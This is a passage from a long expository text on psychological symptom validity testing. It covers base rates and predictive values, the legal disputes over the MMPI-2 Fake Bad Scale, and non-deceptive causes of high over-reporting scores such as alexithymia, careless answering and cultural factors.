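Roor and colleagues skip this step in a worked example about two epilepsy patients who fail a test with a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 90%. One patient has applied for disability benefits, and the other wants to return to work. They use the failure rates from their meta-analysis as base rates, 16% for studies that had not excluded people with incentives and 10% for studies that had. The positive predictive values are 57% for the first patient and 43% for the second.

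But if 10% of honest people fail, a failure rate of 16% implies a base rate of only about 10%, and a failure rate of 10% implies a base rate of zero. The predictive values then drop to 44% and zero. The base rate isn't actually zero, since the studies used several tests with different specificities, but the example does count false positives as real cases. Roor and colleagues consider even the uncorrected 57% too low to settle whether a patient's performance is valid.

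The correction depends heavily on specificity. Among the people with possible nerve poisoning, 57% failed at least one of three tests. If each test has the accuracy in Roor and colleagues' example and the errors are independent, 27% of honest people and 97% of distorting people would fail at least one. The base rate would then be 43%, close to Larrabee's figure. If each test's specificity in this group is 80% instead, the base rate is 17%, close to Young's. McWhirter and colleagues found high failure rates in patients with no obvious incentive, which is some reason to take the lower specificity seriously.

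The estimate also depends on how many failures researchers require. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation* reports that, among adults being assessed for ADHD, rates range from 15% to 49% in studies that count a single failure and from 9% to 19% in studies that require several.

In *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice*, Svete, Tindell and colleagues required three failed scores to class someone as malingering. They examined the records of 1,300 people from a practice in Kentucky, mostly workers' compensation and head injury cases, and classed 24.4% as malingering. Six of the twelve scores came from the MMPI-2-RF, so a very distressed person could fail three on that questionnaire alone. The rate was 16% among people with no history of mental illness and 29% among those with diagnoses in three or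 more categories, as one would expect if illness itself caused some of the failures.

Svete and colleagues also collected earlier estimates, which vary widely even within one kind of case:

| Setting | Estimated rate of malingering |
|---|---|
| Claims of incompetence to stand trial or insanity | 8% to 21% |
| More serious charges, such as murder and robbery | up to 38% |
| Compensation for chronic pain or mild brain injury | 20% to 50% |
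| Veterans claiming disability benefits for PTSD | 30% |
| Students assessed for ADHD or a learning disability | 15% to 50% |

Base rates also vary with who refers the examinee. In the Kentucky practice, the odds of meeting the criterion were about half as high for people referred by their own lawyer as for people referred by the opposing side. Bias in the examiner's judgment probably doesn't explain the difference, because the criterion was a count of test scores. Lawyers may turn away clients whose claims they doubt, or insurers may refer only the claimants they already suspect.

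In ordinary clinics, neuropsychologists' estimates of the base rate have nearly doubled, from 8% in the 2002 survey to a median of 15% in a survey published in 2020. Roor and colleagues point out that the newer figure matches the failure rate in their meta-analysis. This match only weakly confirms the estimate, because clinicians now judge validity largely by these same tests. Whiteside and colleagues report that the share of neuropsychologists who routinely used PVTs rose from 56% in 2007 to 92% in 2015. If clinicians give more tests, they will see more failures, including false ones.

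Failures can be very rare among people who have little to gain. *Base rate of performance invalidity among non-clinical undergraduate research participants* (2014) found that 3 of 133 students failed any PVT. In a group like that, most failures could easily be false positives.

### Several tests together

A single failure is often inconclusive, so psychologists give several tests. To combine them, they can work with odds, which are the probability that a person is feigning divided by the probability that they are not:

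odds after the tests = odds before × likelihood ratio of result 1 × likelihood ratio of result 2

A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If a person fails two independent tests that each have a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds become 36 to 9, or a probability of 80%. In a group of 1,000, 60 of the 100 feigners and 90 of the 900 honest people fail the first test, and 36 of those feigners and 9 of those honest people also fail the second.

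That calculation assumes that honest people who failed one test are no more likely than other honest people to fail the next. If poor memory caused the first failure, it may well cause another. Suppose the results of the two tests correlate at 0.5 among feigners and also among honest people. Then 48 of the 60 feigners fail again, but so do about 50 of the 90 honest people. The probability of feigning after two failures is then 49%, only 9 points above the 40% after one.

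Whiteside and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that validity tests should correlate at 0.50 or less. Correlations are usually higher in a mixed sample than among honest people alone, because feigners tend to fail both tests. The rule is therefore safer than the example suggests, but it doesn't justify treating the tests as independent.

Each additional test also gives an honest person another chance to fail. With five independent tests at 90% specificity, the probability of failing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Five is the median number of PVTs used in clinical practice, according to Whiteside and colleagues.

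For this reason, psychologists usually require at least two failures. The usual justification is that an honest person has a 1 in 10 chance of failing each test and so a 1 in 100 chance of failing both. The 1 in 100 figure applies only to someone who takes exactly two tests. With five tests, about 8% of honest people would fail two or more, and with nine, about 23% would.

Jason Soble, one of the workshop's presenters, describes a study in which researchers gave patients six PVTs and looked at every possible pair and trio. Among patients with valid results, 0% to 4% failed both tests in a pair, and 0% to 6% failed at least two in a trio. These rates are low partly because the researchers used the same six tests to decide whose results were valid.

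For ten embedded tests, Soble cites two studies:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more failures | 77% and 86% | 68% and 76% |
| Three or more failures | 61% and 69% | 90% and 92% |

He therefore recommends requiring three failures when someone takes ten or more embedded tests. Under that rule, the first study's figures give a likelihood ratio of about 6, so failing at least three of ten tests is no stronger evidence than failing the single test described at the start of this section.

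Roor and colleagues advise psychologists to multiply the likelihood ratios of the failed PVTs, but passed tests belong in the calculation too. If each test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 6 and a pass has one of 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44. Someone who fails two of five independent tests then has a combined ratio of 6 × 6 × 0.44³, or about 3.2, which raises the probability of feigning from a base rate of 10% to 26%. An expert who counted only the two failures would arrive at 80%.

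### What a pass means

The *negative predictive value* is the probability that a person who passes is not distorting:

negative predictive value = (1 − b) × specificity / [(1 − b) × specificity + b × (1 − sensitivity)]

Where 10% of people feign, 95% of those who pass the test with 60% sensitivity are honest, compared with 90% of everyone tested. Where 40% feign, the figure for those who pass is 77%, so nearly a quarter of them are feigning. As Svete and colleagues point out, a normal score can't rule out feigning.

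The SIMS has a higher sensitivity than the other test, so passing it is more informative, though failing it is less so. Its negative predictive value is 98% at a base rate of 10% and 92% at 40%. The man in the truck case scored 14, below the cutoff. Even if a psychologist starts from Larrabee's 40% base rate, that result lowers the probability that he is feigning to about 8%. His pass on the word-recognition test supports his memory scores more than his reports of nausea and temper.

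The 8% depends on the SIMS detecting nine in ten feigners among people like him. If feigners in his group are more careful and the SIMS detects only half of them, his pass lowers the probability that he is feigning from 40% to just 34%.

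## The Symptom Validity Scale in court

Experts on opposite sides of injury lawsuits disagreed about how often honest people fail the MMPI-2's Symptom Validity Scale. Starting in 2005, several American judges refused to let juries hear about the scale.

### A scale for injury claimants

In 1991 the psychologist Paul Lees-Haley, with Lue English and Walter Glenn, published the Fake Bad Scale (FBS), a set of 43 MMPI-2 items intended to detect malingering among people claiming compensation for personal injuries.

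Lees-Haley chose the items based partly on his observations of claimants he considered malingerers. Some accounts say he also compared the answers of malingering and genuine claimants, but Williams, Butcher and colleagues (2009) write in *Inaccuracies About the MMPI-2 Fake Bad Scale in the Reply* that nobody checked whether the items separated malingerers from people with real physical complaints. ABA Journal's *Test to Spot Liars Takes Center Stage in Personal Injury Cases* says Lees-Haley tested the scale on three groups, one of them made up of malingering litigants.

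The first cut score was 20. In 1992 Lees-Haley raised it to 24 for men and 26 for women, who tend to score higher.

The MMPI-2's publisher, the University of Minnesota Press, later asked a panel of experts whether to adopt the scale. Most said yes, according to a law firm's guide, *The MMPI-II Faking Bad Scale and Potential Use in Georgia Workers' Compensation*. They added that psychologists should also consider the other validity scales and any physical injury that could raise the score. In January 2007 the FBS became part of the official scoring report. In online guidance, Ben-Porath and Tellegen wrote that for both sexes, a score above 22 should raise concerns and a score above 28 very significant concerns.

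That September a Florida judge called the scale's name "pejorative and derogatory and thus prejudicial". By December the publisher had renamed it the Symptom Validity Scale but kept the initials FBS. The items and scoring did not change, and Williams and colleagues considered the new name close to an admission that the scale does not specifically measure faking. In 2008 the MMPI-2-RF included a shorter version, FBS-r, with 30 of the 43 items.

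### Common complaints in large numbers

Many FBS items describe pain, poor sleep, tension and other complaints that real patients often have, whereas an infrequency scale counts answers that almost nobody gives. Invented examples of such FBS items are "My neck aches most days" and "I wake up tired". The FBS shares 13 items with the MMPI-2's Hypochondriasis scale and 14 with its Health Concerns scale.

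Eight of the Symptom Validity Scale's items also appear on the S scale, which measures overly favourable self-presentation. These items are presumably meant to detect claimants who exaggerate an injury but deny any other faults.

Even healthy people give many of the scored answers. In the MMPI-2's general sample, men average 11.7 and women 13.8. An FBS score is therefore suspicious only if it is higher than real patients' scores. This makes the FBS similar to the SIRS scales that measure whether someone reports an implausible number of real symptoms.

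This approach can catch people F misses, because someone who invents neck pain has no reason to claim anything bizarre. Williams and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Glenn Larrabee in which the FBS identified 11 of 12 people as malingering and F identified three. All 12 had already failed PVTs, so the study cannot show how often the FBS flags honest people.

The Response Bias Scale (RBS) came out in 2007. Roger Gervais, Ben-Porath and two colleagues developed it by comparing disability claimants who failed a PVT with claimants who passed, and keeping the 28 MMPI-2 items that best distinguished the two groups. If people who failed the Word Memory Test more often said they lost track of conversations (an invented example), that item could go on the scale even if it was neither rare nor suspicious-looking.

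The RBS therefore links what people report to how they perform on PVTs, which is useful when an examinee has not taken one. But errors in the PVTs used to build the RBS carry over to it. If some claimants failed those tests because they were ill, the RBS may count ill people's complaints as signs of distortion.

### The case against the FBS

James Butcher, who had helped to develop the MMPI-2, led the criticism. In *The construct validity of the Lees-Haley Fake Bad Scale* (2003), he and three colleagues noted that little psychometric information existed about the scale, which was already 12 years old. They examined profiles from six settings and argued that the scale measured general maladjustment and bodily complaints more than malingering.

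The critics' best evidence comes from 2,054 women in voluntary inpatient treatment for eating disorders. All had passed the usual checks on the MMPI-2's other validity scales.

| FBS score | Women who reached it |
|---|---|
| 20 or more (the original cut) | 62% |
| Above 28 (the publisher's higher cut) | 11% |
| 30 or more | 8% |

A chapter that the publisher's guidance recommended had said that scores of 30 or more "never or rarely produce false-positive errors".

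Ben-Porath and three colleagues replied that many people with eating disorders may have disability claims. Williams and colleagues answered that these women were not seeking disability payments. If nearly all of the women were honest, the higher cut score has a specificity of about 89% in this group, just short of the usual 90% standard, compared with only 38% for the original cut score.

The comparison with other scales is less damaging to the FBS than the critics suggest. Fp flagged only 0.2% of the women, but Fb flagged 9%, about as many as scored 30 or more on the FBS. F flagged nobody because the researchers had already removed everyone with a high F score.

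Williams and colleagues also describe a patient with bulimia who scored 29. Her psychologist followed the publisher's guidance and raised possible malingering in a report, and her insurer then stopped paying for inpatient care. The insurer reversed its decision after a more senior psychologist reviewed the case.

The objection about women rests on the common cut score. Women are more likely than men to give the scored answer, by at least five percentage points, on almost half of the 43 items. Men are more likely to do so on only one. A raw score of 29 is therefore less unusual for a woman:

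T for women = 50 + 10 × (29 − 13.76) / 4.14 = 87

T for men = 50 + 10 × (29 − 11.67) / 3.81 = 95

This shows that failing at the same cut score is weaker evidence against a woman when she is compared with other women. It does not show that honest women fail more often, because that depends on the scores of women who are ill or injured.

### The case for the FBS

In *The MMPI-2 Symptom Validity Scale (FBS) Is an Empirically Validated Measure*, Ben-Porath, Greve and colleagues (2009) responded with data on patients with and without a financial reason to exaggerate, and on people who reported PTSD after either a confirmed major trauma or trivial stress.

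| Patients | Number | Score of 23 to 28 | Score above 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various illnesses, no known incentive | 1,052 | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Chronic pain, no incentive | 118 | 23.9% | 1.5% |
| Chronic pain, incentive | 738 | 37.8% | 27.5% |
| Mild brain injury, no incentive | 11 | 36.4% | 0% |
| Mild brain injury, incentive | 135 | 32.6% | 28.9% |
| PTSD, major trauma | 48 | 31.3% | 8.3% |
| PTSD, trivial stress | 58 | 41.4% | 48.3% |

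Scores above 28 are rare without an incentive and fairly common with one. The best evidence comes from the pain patients, because the sample with mild brain injury was so small. None of those 11 people scored above 28, but the true rate could still be more than 20%.

Ben-Porath and colleagues cite a study of workers' compensation in Louisiana to address the objection that people with incentives may be more distressed because lawsuits are stressful. Compared with patients who had no incentive, workers with state claims had about 7 times the odds of a very high FBS score, and workers with federal claims, which pay more, had about 13 times the odds. The pattern held regardless of injury severity. Stress alone does not easily explain it, although the two groups of workers may have differed in other ways.

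The table also gives reason to doubt the publisher's lower cut score. About 40% of the people with PTSD after a major trauma scored above 22. In one study of pain patients, 32% of malingerers and 26% of other patients scored from 23 to 28. Ben-Porath and colleagues accept that scores in this range should not count as a sign of malingering in people with pain, which is hard to reconcile with guidance that such scores "should raise concerns".

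Suppose the man from the truck case has chronic neck pain and scores 25. If 40% of people like him are malingering, that score raises the probability that he is malingering to only about 45%. If he scores 30, the probability depends on which study the psychologist uses. In the study just mentioned, 62% of definite malingerers and 2% of other patients scored above 28, which would raise the probability to 95%. In a larger sample, the rates for men were 54.5% and 14.5%, which would raise it to 71%.

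That larger sample is also the main evidence on bias against women. Among patients not classed as malingering, 11.3% of women and 14.5% of men scored above 28, which counts against the claim that honest women fail more often than honest men. But both rates are far above the 1.5% in the table, and both put specificity below the 90% standard.

The women's figures are also inconsistent. The paper classed 19.4% of the women as malingering and reports that 55.9% of them, and 11.3% of the other women, scored above 28. These rates imply that about 20% of all the women scored above 28, but the paper gives 30.9%. Perhaps Ben-Porath and colleagues left doubtful cases out of the error rates, as they did in another analysis of pain patients. Counting a high FBS score as evidence of malingering raised the share of women classed as malingerers from 19.4% to 25.7%, and the share of men from 25.6% to 28.9%.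 The increase was larger for women, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The pooled studies

In 2006 Nathaniel Nelson, Jerry Sweet and George Demakis pooled 19 studies with 3,664 people, including 1,615 over-reporters. The FBS separated over-reporters from the comparison group with a d of 0.96, compared with 0.63 for F. At those effect sizes, a cut score that passes 90% of the comparison group flags about 37% of over-reporters on the FBS and 26% on F. F did much better in Rogers and colleagues' analysis of feigned mental disorders, probably because many of the people in the studies Nelson and colleagues pooled were exaggerating injuries instead.

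Nelson and his colleagues left out studies that used the FBS to decide who was over-reporting, which avoids the most obvious circularity. But at least two of the 19 studies were Lees-Haley's own, including the one that introduced the scale. Results also varied widely with the condition and the comparison group, so 0.96 is not a good guide to any one kind of case.

Williams and colleagues found that the largest effect came from people with chronic neck pain who were not seeking compensation and had passed a malingering test. Nelson and his colleagues had counted these people as over-reporters, although their high scores more likely came from distress that appears as physical symptoms.

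An updated analysis in 2010 covered 5,341 people and again supported the scale's use in legal cases. It still included the neck pain study. Paul Arbisi, who had written the critical 2003 paper with Butcher, co-wrote the 2010 analysis. His participation makes it harder to dismiss the result as the work of the scale's supporters, though it doesn't solve the problem of identifying honest claimants.

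### What the judges decided

In March 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that expert witnesses had cited the FBS in hundreds of cases. Legal Newsline's *'My Bad,' say insurers, of contentious faker-finder test*, a summary of the report, adds that 75% of neuropsychologists who testified for the defence had used it, and that Lees-Haley earned 95% of his income as a defence expert. The *Journal* also published all 43 items with the scoring key, so future claimants could easily prepare for the test.

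American courts use two main standards for scientific evidence. Under the *Frye* standard, which dates from 1923, a judge admits a method only if specialists in the field generally accept it. Under the *Daubert* standard, which the Supreme Court set out in 1993, the judge also considers the method's error rate and whether it has been tested and peer reviewed. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert*, but the judges in Florida who excluded the FBS applied *Frye*.

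| Case | Place | Main reason for excluding the FBS |
|---|---|---|
| *Vandergracht v. Progressive Express* (2005) | Hillsborough County, Florida | Too little evidence that other psychologists accepted it |
| *Williams v. CSX Transportation* (2007) | Hillsborough County, Florida | Subjective interpretation, changing cut scores, false positives and bias against women and badly injured people |
| *Stith v. Williams* (2008) | Palm Beach County, Florida | Real symptoms of injury raise the score, and women score higher |
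| *Anderson v. E&S International* (2008) | Alameda County, California | The defence had not shown general acceptance of a new technique |
| *Limbaugh-Kirker v. Dicosta* (2009) | Lee County, Florida | The judge found the earlier Florida rulings persuasive |

A Hillsborough court also excluded the scale in *Davidson v. Strawberry Petroleum* in 2007. Hsieh (2008), in *Defense experts using controversial 'malingering' test*, dates three Florida exclusions to 2007, but the case list in Williams and colleagues dates *Vandergracht* to 2005.

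*Williams v. CSX* had the fullest hearing. The defence presented eight experts, including Ben-Porath, who testified, and Lees-Haley, who submitted a written statement. Butcher testified for the injured man. He told the judge that 44% of women in psychiatric hospitals would count as malingering at a cut score of 22. Ben-Porath and colleagues object that nobody recommended such a low cut score for women with a psychiatric history, and that Butcher did not know whether the women had any incentive to exaggerate. Both objections are sound, though the publisher told psychologists in its guidance to be concerned about anyone who scored above 22.

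Some of the judge's reasons would exclude other scales too. Proposed cut scores for F vary even more widely than those for the FBS, and F's official cut score has also changed over the years. Anyone who counts the answers on the FBS will get the same total, so the scoring is not subjective. But experts interpret the total differently, and an expert who can choose a cut score after seeing the result has too much freedom.

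The judge in *Limbaugh-Kirker* relied on the four earlier Florida opinions, particularly the one in *Williams v. CSX*, so the five rulings are not all independent. But she had also read testimony from two of the scale's leading defenders, Larrabee and Manfred Greiffenstein, and Butcher took no part in her case. That weakens Ben-Porath and colleagues' suggestion that judges excluded the scale because Butcher had misled them.

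Whether the FBS is generally accepted also depends on whose views the court considers. A 2007 survey found that it was the third most widely used validity test among neuropsychologists. A judge who considered only their views might admit it, even though MMPI-2 users as a whole openly disagree about it.

### Courts that allowed it

Ben-Porath and colleagues write that courts had admitted testimony based partly on the FBS in hundreds of cases without objection. They cite two from 2007, *McKinney-Prude v. Detroit Board of Education* and *Moore v. Daimler Chrysler*. If nobody objects, the judge does not have to decide whether the scale is reliable, so these cases show little more than that experts used it.

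*Nason v. Shafranski* (2008) is stronger support. A Florida judge admitted the evidence after a *Frye* challenge but limited how the expert could use it to address malingering.

Two of their other examples look different in Williams and colleagues' account. In *Solomon v. TK Power*, the claimant's lawyer withdrew her objection because she thought hearing the defence expert would make the jury more generous to her client. The defence then offered more money and the case settled. In *Upchurch v. Broward County School Board*, the defence stopped relying on the FBS, authorised the claimant's treatment and agreed to pay her lawyer's fees.

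Ben-Porath and colleagues also point out that the FBS had never failed a *Daubert* challenge, but they name no case in which it survived one. Both sides had a financial interest in how people viewed these cases. Ben-Porath earned royalties from the MMPI-2-RF, and Butcher earned them from a competing interpretive report for the MMPI-2 and testified in injury cases.

Claimants sometimes did better by challenging the FBS in front of the jury than by keeping it out. In a California trial in 2008, a psychologist used the scale to argue that a claimant was malingering. Under cross-examination he conceded that patients with chronic pain, poor sleep or emotional distress could have many of the symptoms on the scale. The jury found for the claimant after three hours.

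### Later challenges and the MMPI-3

Lawyers have challenged other validity tests on similar grounds. Ben-Porath and colleagues list the usual arguments: that the evidence is more prejudicial than informative, that it attacks the claimant's character, that it takes over the jury's job of judging credibility, or that the method is unreliable. They cite *United States v. Bitton* (2008), a federal case in Utah, as an example of such techniques withstanding a direct challenge. An expert for the prosecution concluded from other tests that the defendant was feigning an intellectual disability, and the judge found him competent to stand trial. The ruling did not mention the FBS or the MMPI-2, so it supports validity testing in general more than it supports this scale.

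Plaintiffs' lawyers have continued to challenge the FBS. *Debunking Claims of Exaggeration and Malingering*, a chapter in a legal practice book, offers sample motions and orders against the scale and an appendix on the US Social Security Administration's refusal to pay for malingering tests. In 2024, Leonhard and Leonhard's law review article extended the criticism to PVTs.

The FBS is still widely used. In a 2015 survey of neuropsychologists, it was the most popular symptom validity scale on the MMPI-2 and one of the two most popular on the MMPI-2-RF. The MMPI-3 keeps the FBS and the RBS among its five over-reporting scales. Psychologists now interpret them with T scores instead of raw cut scores, but these scores come from a single reference group of men and women, so the critics' objection to using one standard for both sexes still applies.

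## Other reasons for a high over-reporting score

An expert who tells a court that a claimant's FBS score of 30 shows malingering is claiming that the claimant's account is inaccurate, that she knows it is, and that she is giving it for money. The score is direct evidence only that the account is inaccurate. People can be wrong about their symptoms without knowing it, and someone who exaggerates on purpose may want something other than money.

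A high score doesn't prove that a patient's answers are inaccurate. If a patient with a dissociative disorder says that her hands feel like someone else's, and they do, her answer is true and the scale wrongly counts it as evidence of over-reporting. If she is too ill to describe her feelings accurately, her answers are inaccurate, but she isn't lying. Her high score is then a false positive only if the psychologist is using the scale to detect lies rather than inaccurate answers.

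### Careless answers

Careless answering can raise infrequency scores. In *False Feigners, Continued*, Burchett, Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of mixing several kinds of careless answering on one test. They took the MMPI-2-RF answers of 156 forensic inpatients, none of whom had a raised validity score, and divided the test into thirds. They then replaced 40% of the answers in each third, using "true" in one, "false" in another and random answers in the last.

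The average Fp-r score rose from 52 to 79–88, depending on the order, and 10–24% of the questionnaires reached T = 100. Screening with VRIN-r and TRIN-r reduced this to 4–12%, and adding CRIN reduced it to 2–10%. The rates might be higher among very ill patients, who honestly endorse some rare items and so need fewer accidental ones to reach the cut score.

### Severe illness

Genuine patients, especially trauma patients, can score high because they really have symptoms that few other people have.

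A psychologist can't confirm this explanation by pointing to the patient's high depression score, because that score comes from the same doubtful self-report. The legal psychologist Harald Merckelbach and his colleagues Dandachi-FitzGerald and Wise call this reasoning circular in *The place of validity tests in psychiatric diagnosis* (2025). Evidence that the illness is severe has to come from another source, such as hospital records or nurses' observations.

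### Difficulty identifying feelings

People with *alexithymia* have lasting difficulty recognising and describing their own feelings and bodily sensations, which they must do to answer a symptom questionnaire. If they can't tell whether a tight chest comes from fear, anger or a heart problem, they may report all three. They may also rate an ordinary ache as severe because it seems threatening.

*Alexithymia, self-reported external gain expectations, and overreporting on symptom validity tests* (Dandachi-FitzGerald, Hoes and colleagues, 2026) examined whether alexithymia is associated with over-reporting even in patients who expect no gain. The study used the records of 168 patients whom a Maastricht hospital assessed in 2018 and 2019. About half had mood disorders. The patients took the SIMS, the Fs scale of rare physical complaints, and a 20-item alexithymia questionnaire. They also ticked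 which of 12 kinds of practical help they expected from the clinician, such as help with work, housing or insurance. Seventy-three ticked at least one, 84 ticked none, and 11 did not complete the list.

Across the whole sample, alexithymia correlated at 0.44 with the SIMS and 0.31 with Fs, though the paper's discussion gives these correlations as 0.45 and 0.26. The table compares the two groups.

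| | Expected gains (73) | Expected none (84) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of alexithymia with SIMS | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Correlation of alexithymia with Fs | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| SIMS above 16 | 26% | 29% |
| Fs above T = 100 | 4% | 4% |

The paper reports a confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.47 for the correlation of 0.27, which would include zero, or no relation. The standard formula gives a lower limit of +0.04, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

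The correlation between alexithymia and over-reporting persisted among patients who expected to gain nothing, so it did not arise only because people who wanted something exaggerated on every questionnaire. Alexithymia explained 11% of the variance in a combined over-reporting score, and expected gains explained almost no additional variance.

However, the list of gains is a weak measure of the incentive to over-report. Of the 73 patients, 46 wanted help with work and 35 with study or training, but only nine mentioned benefits, eight legal matters and seven insurance. A patient who wants help returning to work has little reason to look more ill. The similar failure rates in the two groups are therefore weak evidence about people who are suing.

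General distress may also explain much of the correlation. Distress correlated at 0.50 with alexithymia and 0.61 with the SIMS, and holding it constant lowers the correlation between those two from 0.44 to about 0.20. Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues chose not to adjust for distress because they thought this could hide a real connection. Their choice is defensible, since alexithymia may itself raise distress scores, but very unhappy people may also score high on all three questionnaires.

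The researchers also point out that the SIMS correlated at 0.46 with difficulty identifying feelings but only 0.18 with a habit of focusing on external events, which the alexithymia questionnaire also measures. They argue that indiscriminate exaggeration would raise both correlations. But the items about external events measure a thinking style, which someone exaggerating an illness has little reason to claim. Those items also have a reliability of only 0.45, which weakens any correlation with them.

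### Fear of being refused help

A patient may exaggerate because they expect to be turned away if their symptoms sound mild. In *Symptom overreporting and its consequences for treatment* (2025), Merckelbach and Dandachi-FitzGerald list concern about being denied care among the reasons for over-reporting.

In 1996, David Berry and six colleagues asked people to imagine that they had struggled alone for a year and that the local clinic had a long waiting list, with priority for severe cases. The clinic would use the MMPI-2 to judge severity. The participants' scores resembled those of people told to fake an illness.

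Many clinicians call such behaviour a cry for help. Critics object that everyone who sees a clinician wants help, and that nobody could disprove the claim that a patient is crying for help unconsciously. When 22 psychologists read Berry's instructions and could choose several labels, 77% chose "cry for help", 36% chose "feigning" and 32% chose "malingering". A patient who exaggerates on purpose to get treated sooner is feigning but not malingering, because treatment is not a gain outside the sick role.

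### Functional disorders, language and culture

Functional disorders cause real symptoms that often don't follow the patterns of structural disease. A scale that counts complaints rare among other medical patients may therefore count symptoms that patients with these disorders really have. Patients whose distress appears as physical symptoms tend to score high on F-r, but their average score doesn't indicate how many of them described their symptoms accurately.

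Someone reading in a second language may miss a "not" or take an idiom literally. A fluent reader may come from a community where a supposedly rare answer is common, as with one Fp-r item among Hispanic or Latino inpatients. One such item adds only one point, so culture convincingly explains a high score only if it accounts for many of the answers. The psychologist can check by asking the person what they meant by each answer.

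People also learn from others what an illness is supposed to look like. Merckelbach and his colleagues cite a rise in unusual tics among adolescents, which researchers have linked to heavy use of TikTok, where exaggerated portrayals of Tourette syndrome are common.

### Factitious disorder

People with factitious disorder knowingly fabricate symptoms because they want to be patients. This is feigning, but their motive means it isn't malingering. A validity scale can't distinguish factitious disorder from malingering, because the same invented symptoms produce the same score whatever the motive.

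A willingness to undergo invasive procedures or take drugs with harmful side effects suggests that a person is not malingering, since malingerers seldom show it. But there are exceptions. Merckelbach and his colleagues describe a young asylum seeker who was treated for trauma and psychosis and received asylum on medical grounds. Other sources later revealed that she had invented her history and symptoms. She had taken her medication to look convincing, and it had caused serious side effects.

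### Antisocial traits

Some psychologists try to infer the motive from the person's character. Since its third edition, the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, has treated antisocial personality disorder as a reason to suspect malingering. To test this link, van Impelen and colleagues compared SIMS scores with antisocial behaviour in their 57 Dutch forensic patients and in 45 inmates of a Berlin youth prison.

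In the hospital, researchers rated six weeks of daily staff records for aggression and other misbehaviour. The ratings correlated at −0.04 with SIMS scores, and none of the nine men with antisocial personality disorder scored above the cutoff. In the prison, SIMS scores correlated at −0.05 with disciplinary punishments and at −0.14 with being a serious repeat offender. The correlation with sentence length was 0.23, which was not statistically significant.

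SIMS scores correlated at 0.55 with self-reported psychopathic traits among the 70 men who completed both questionnaires. Yet only 6 of the 32 men with high psychopathy scores over-reported. In the prison, men who cared less about making a good impression scored higher on both questionnaires, which explains part of the correlation.

Only 11 men in the two samples scored above the SIMS cutoff, and nearly all had already been sentenced, so a link among people awaiting trial remains possible. Even a real link may be of little use. In the study that found the strongest link, all the malingerers had antisocial personality disorder, but so did 55% of the other patients. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8, much lower than that of a typical validity test.

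### Exaggerating and inventing

A claimant may exaggerate mild depression or report depression they don't have, and a court might compensate the two differently. Mazza, Orrù and colleagues (2019), in *Indicators to distinguish symptom accentuators from symptom producers*, tried to tell the two apart in 132 Italians suing over psychological injuries. All had a diagnosis of adjustment disorder, a strong emotional reaction to a stressful event.

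A psychiatrist and a psychologist first judged whether each claimant's documents matched the diagnosis, whether the emotions shown at interview matched it, and whether the reported symptoms matched the claimant's problems in daily life. They classed claimants with no mismatches as consistent, those with matching documents and one mismatch elsewhere as exaggerating, and those with at least two mismatches as inventing.

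| Average score | Consistent (49) | Exaggerating (44) | Inventing (39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS | 10.4 | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| F-r | 63 | 71 | 84 |
| Fp-r | 59 | 63 | 73 |

The groups' average scores differ clearly, but individual scores overlap. A SIMS cut score halfway between the exaggerating and inventing groups would misclassify nearly three in ten people in each. Computer models that combined several scores classified 67% to 72% of people correctly, compared with about a third by guessing. A simpler rule that used only the SIMS also reached 67%, but it classified people with the very highest scores as exaggerating instead of inventing, which makes little sense and probably reflects a few unusual claimants.

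The greater weakness is how Mazza and colleagues formed the groups. Someone with alexithymia might show little emotion at interview and describe their daily life poorly, and the researchers would then have classed them as inventing an illness they had. The researchers also required every participant to have a diagnosis of the illness that 39 of them were supposedly inventing. The study shows that SIMS scores rise with the number of mismatches clinicians see, but not that the SIMS can tell exaggeration from invention.

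### The dispute over wording

Because so many causes can raise a score, Merckelbach and his colleagues prefer "over-reporting" to "feigning" or "malingering" in clinical work. They argue that a psychologist can support "over-reporting" with a test result but needs evidence about the person's mind to use the other terms. They also think the accusatory terms discourage clinicians from using the tests. They object even to "non-credible", because judging credibility is a court's job and a real delusion is not credible in the everyday sense either.

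Some researchers still want clinicians to use the tests in treatment. *Symptom overreporting and its consequences for treatment* links over-reporting, whatever its cause, to poorer adherence, higher dropout and weaker relationships with therapists. A therapist who knows about a high score can discuss it with the patient and ask relatives for their account. This is sensible advice, but the link with dropout does not show that such conversations improve treatment, and a trial would be needed to test whether they do.

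Others hold that deliberate feigning is the best explanation when the score is extreme and the incentive is clear. In a 2006 study of 332 people with work-related brain injuries, Kevin Bianchini and two colleagues found that exaggeration was associated with the amount of compensation available but not with the severity of the injury. They concluded that money "motivates intentional symptom exaggeration". Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues accept that the evidence for such a link is robust in litigation and insurance cases. They also quote a review of performance tests which found that pain, fatigue, depression and a "cry for help" rarely cause people to fail.

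The size of the score helps show which view fits a particular case. On the hospital study's figures, a patient whose alexithymia is two standard deviations above average would be expected to score about 18 on the SIMS, enough to fail. Only about 2% of such patients would reach 30. Alexithymia is therefore a reasonable explanation for a narrow failure but a poor one for an extreme score. If a claimant with a large settlement pending scores 40, answers consistently, and has no record of severe illness, feigning is much more likely.

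Merckelbach and his colleagues might well agree about that claimant. They accept that a score below chance shows intent, and that failing several tests while managing a complicated daily life raises suspicion of intent. Their example is someone who does very badly on an easy memory test but plays at a local bridge club.

### What a report can say

Suppose the woman from the shop has an Fp score of 110 and passes the consistency scales. The psychologist could write:

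> Ms A. answered the questionnaire consistently. She reported many more unusual symptoms than most psychiatric patients, including those with PTSD, so her scores probably overstate her problems. Her medical records contain no mention of psychosis or dissociation, which might have explained these answers. The test cannot show whether she exaggerated deliberately. This opinion about PTSD is therefore based mainly on her records, her sister's account and her behaviour at interview.

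The reader can see from this wording whom she was compared with, which explanations the psychologist checked, and how the result affects the diagnosis. If she had failed the SIMS, the psychologist should also have explained what it measures, because a judge who saw "Malingered" in its full name might assume that failing it proves malingering.

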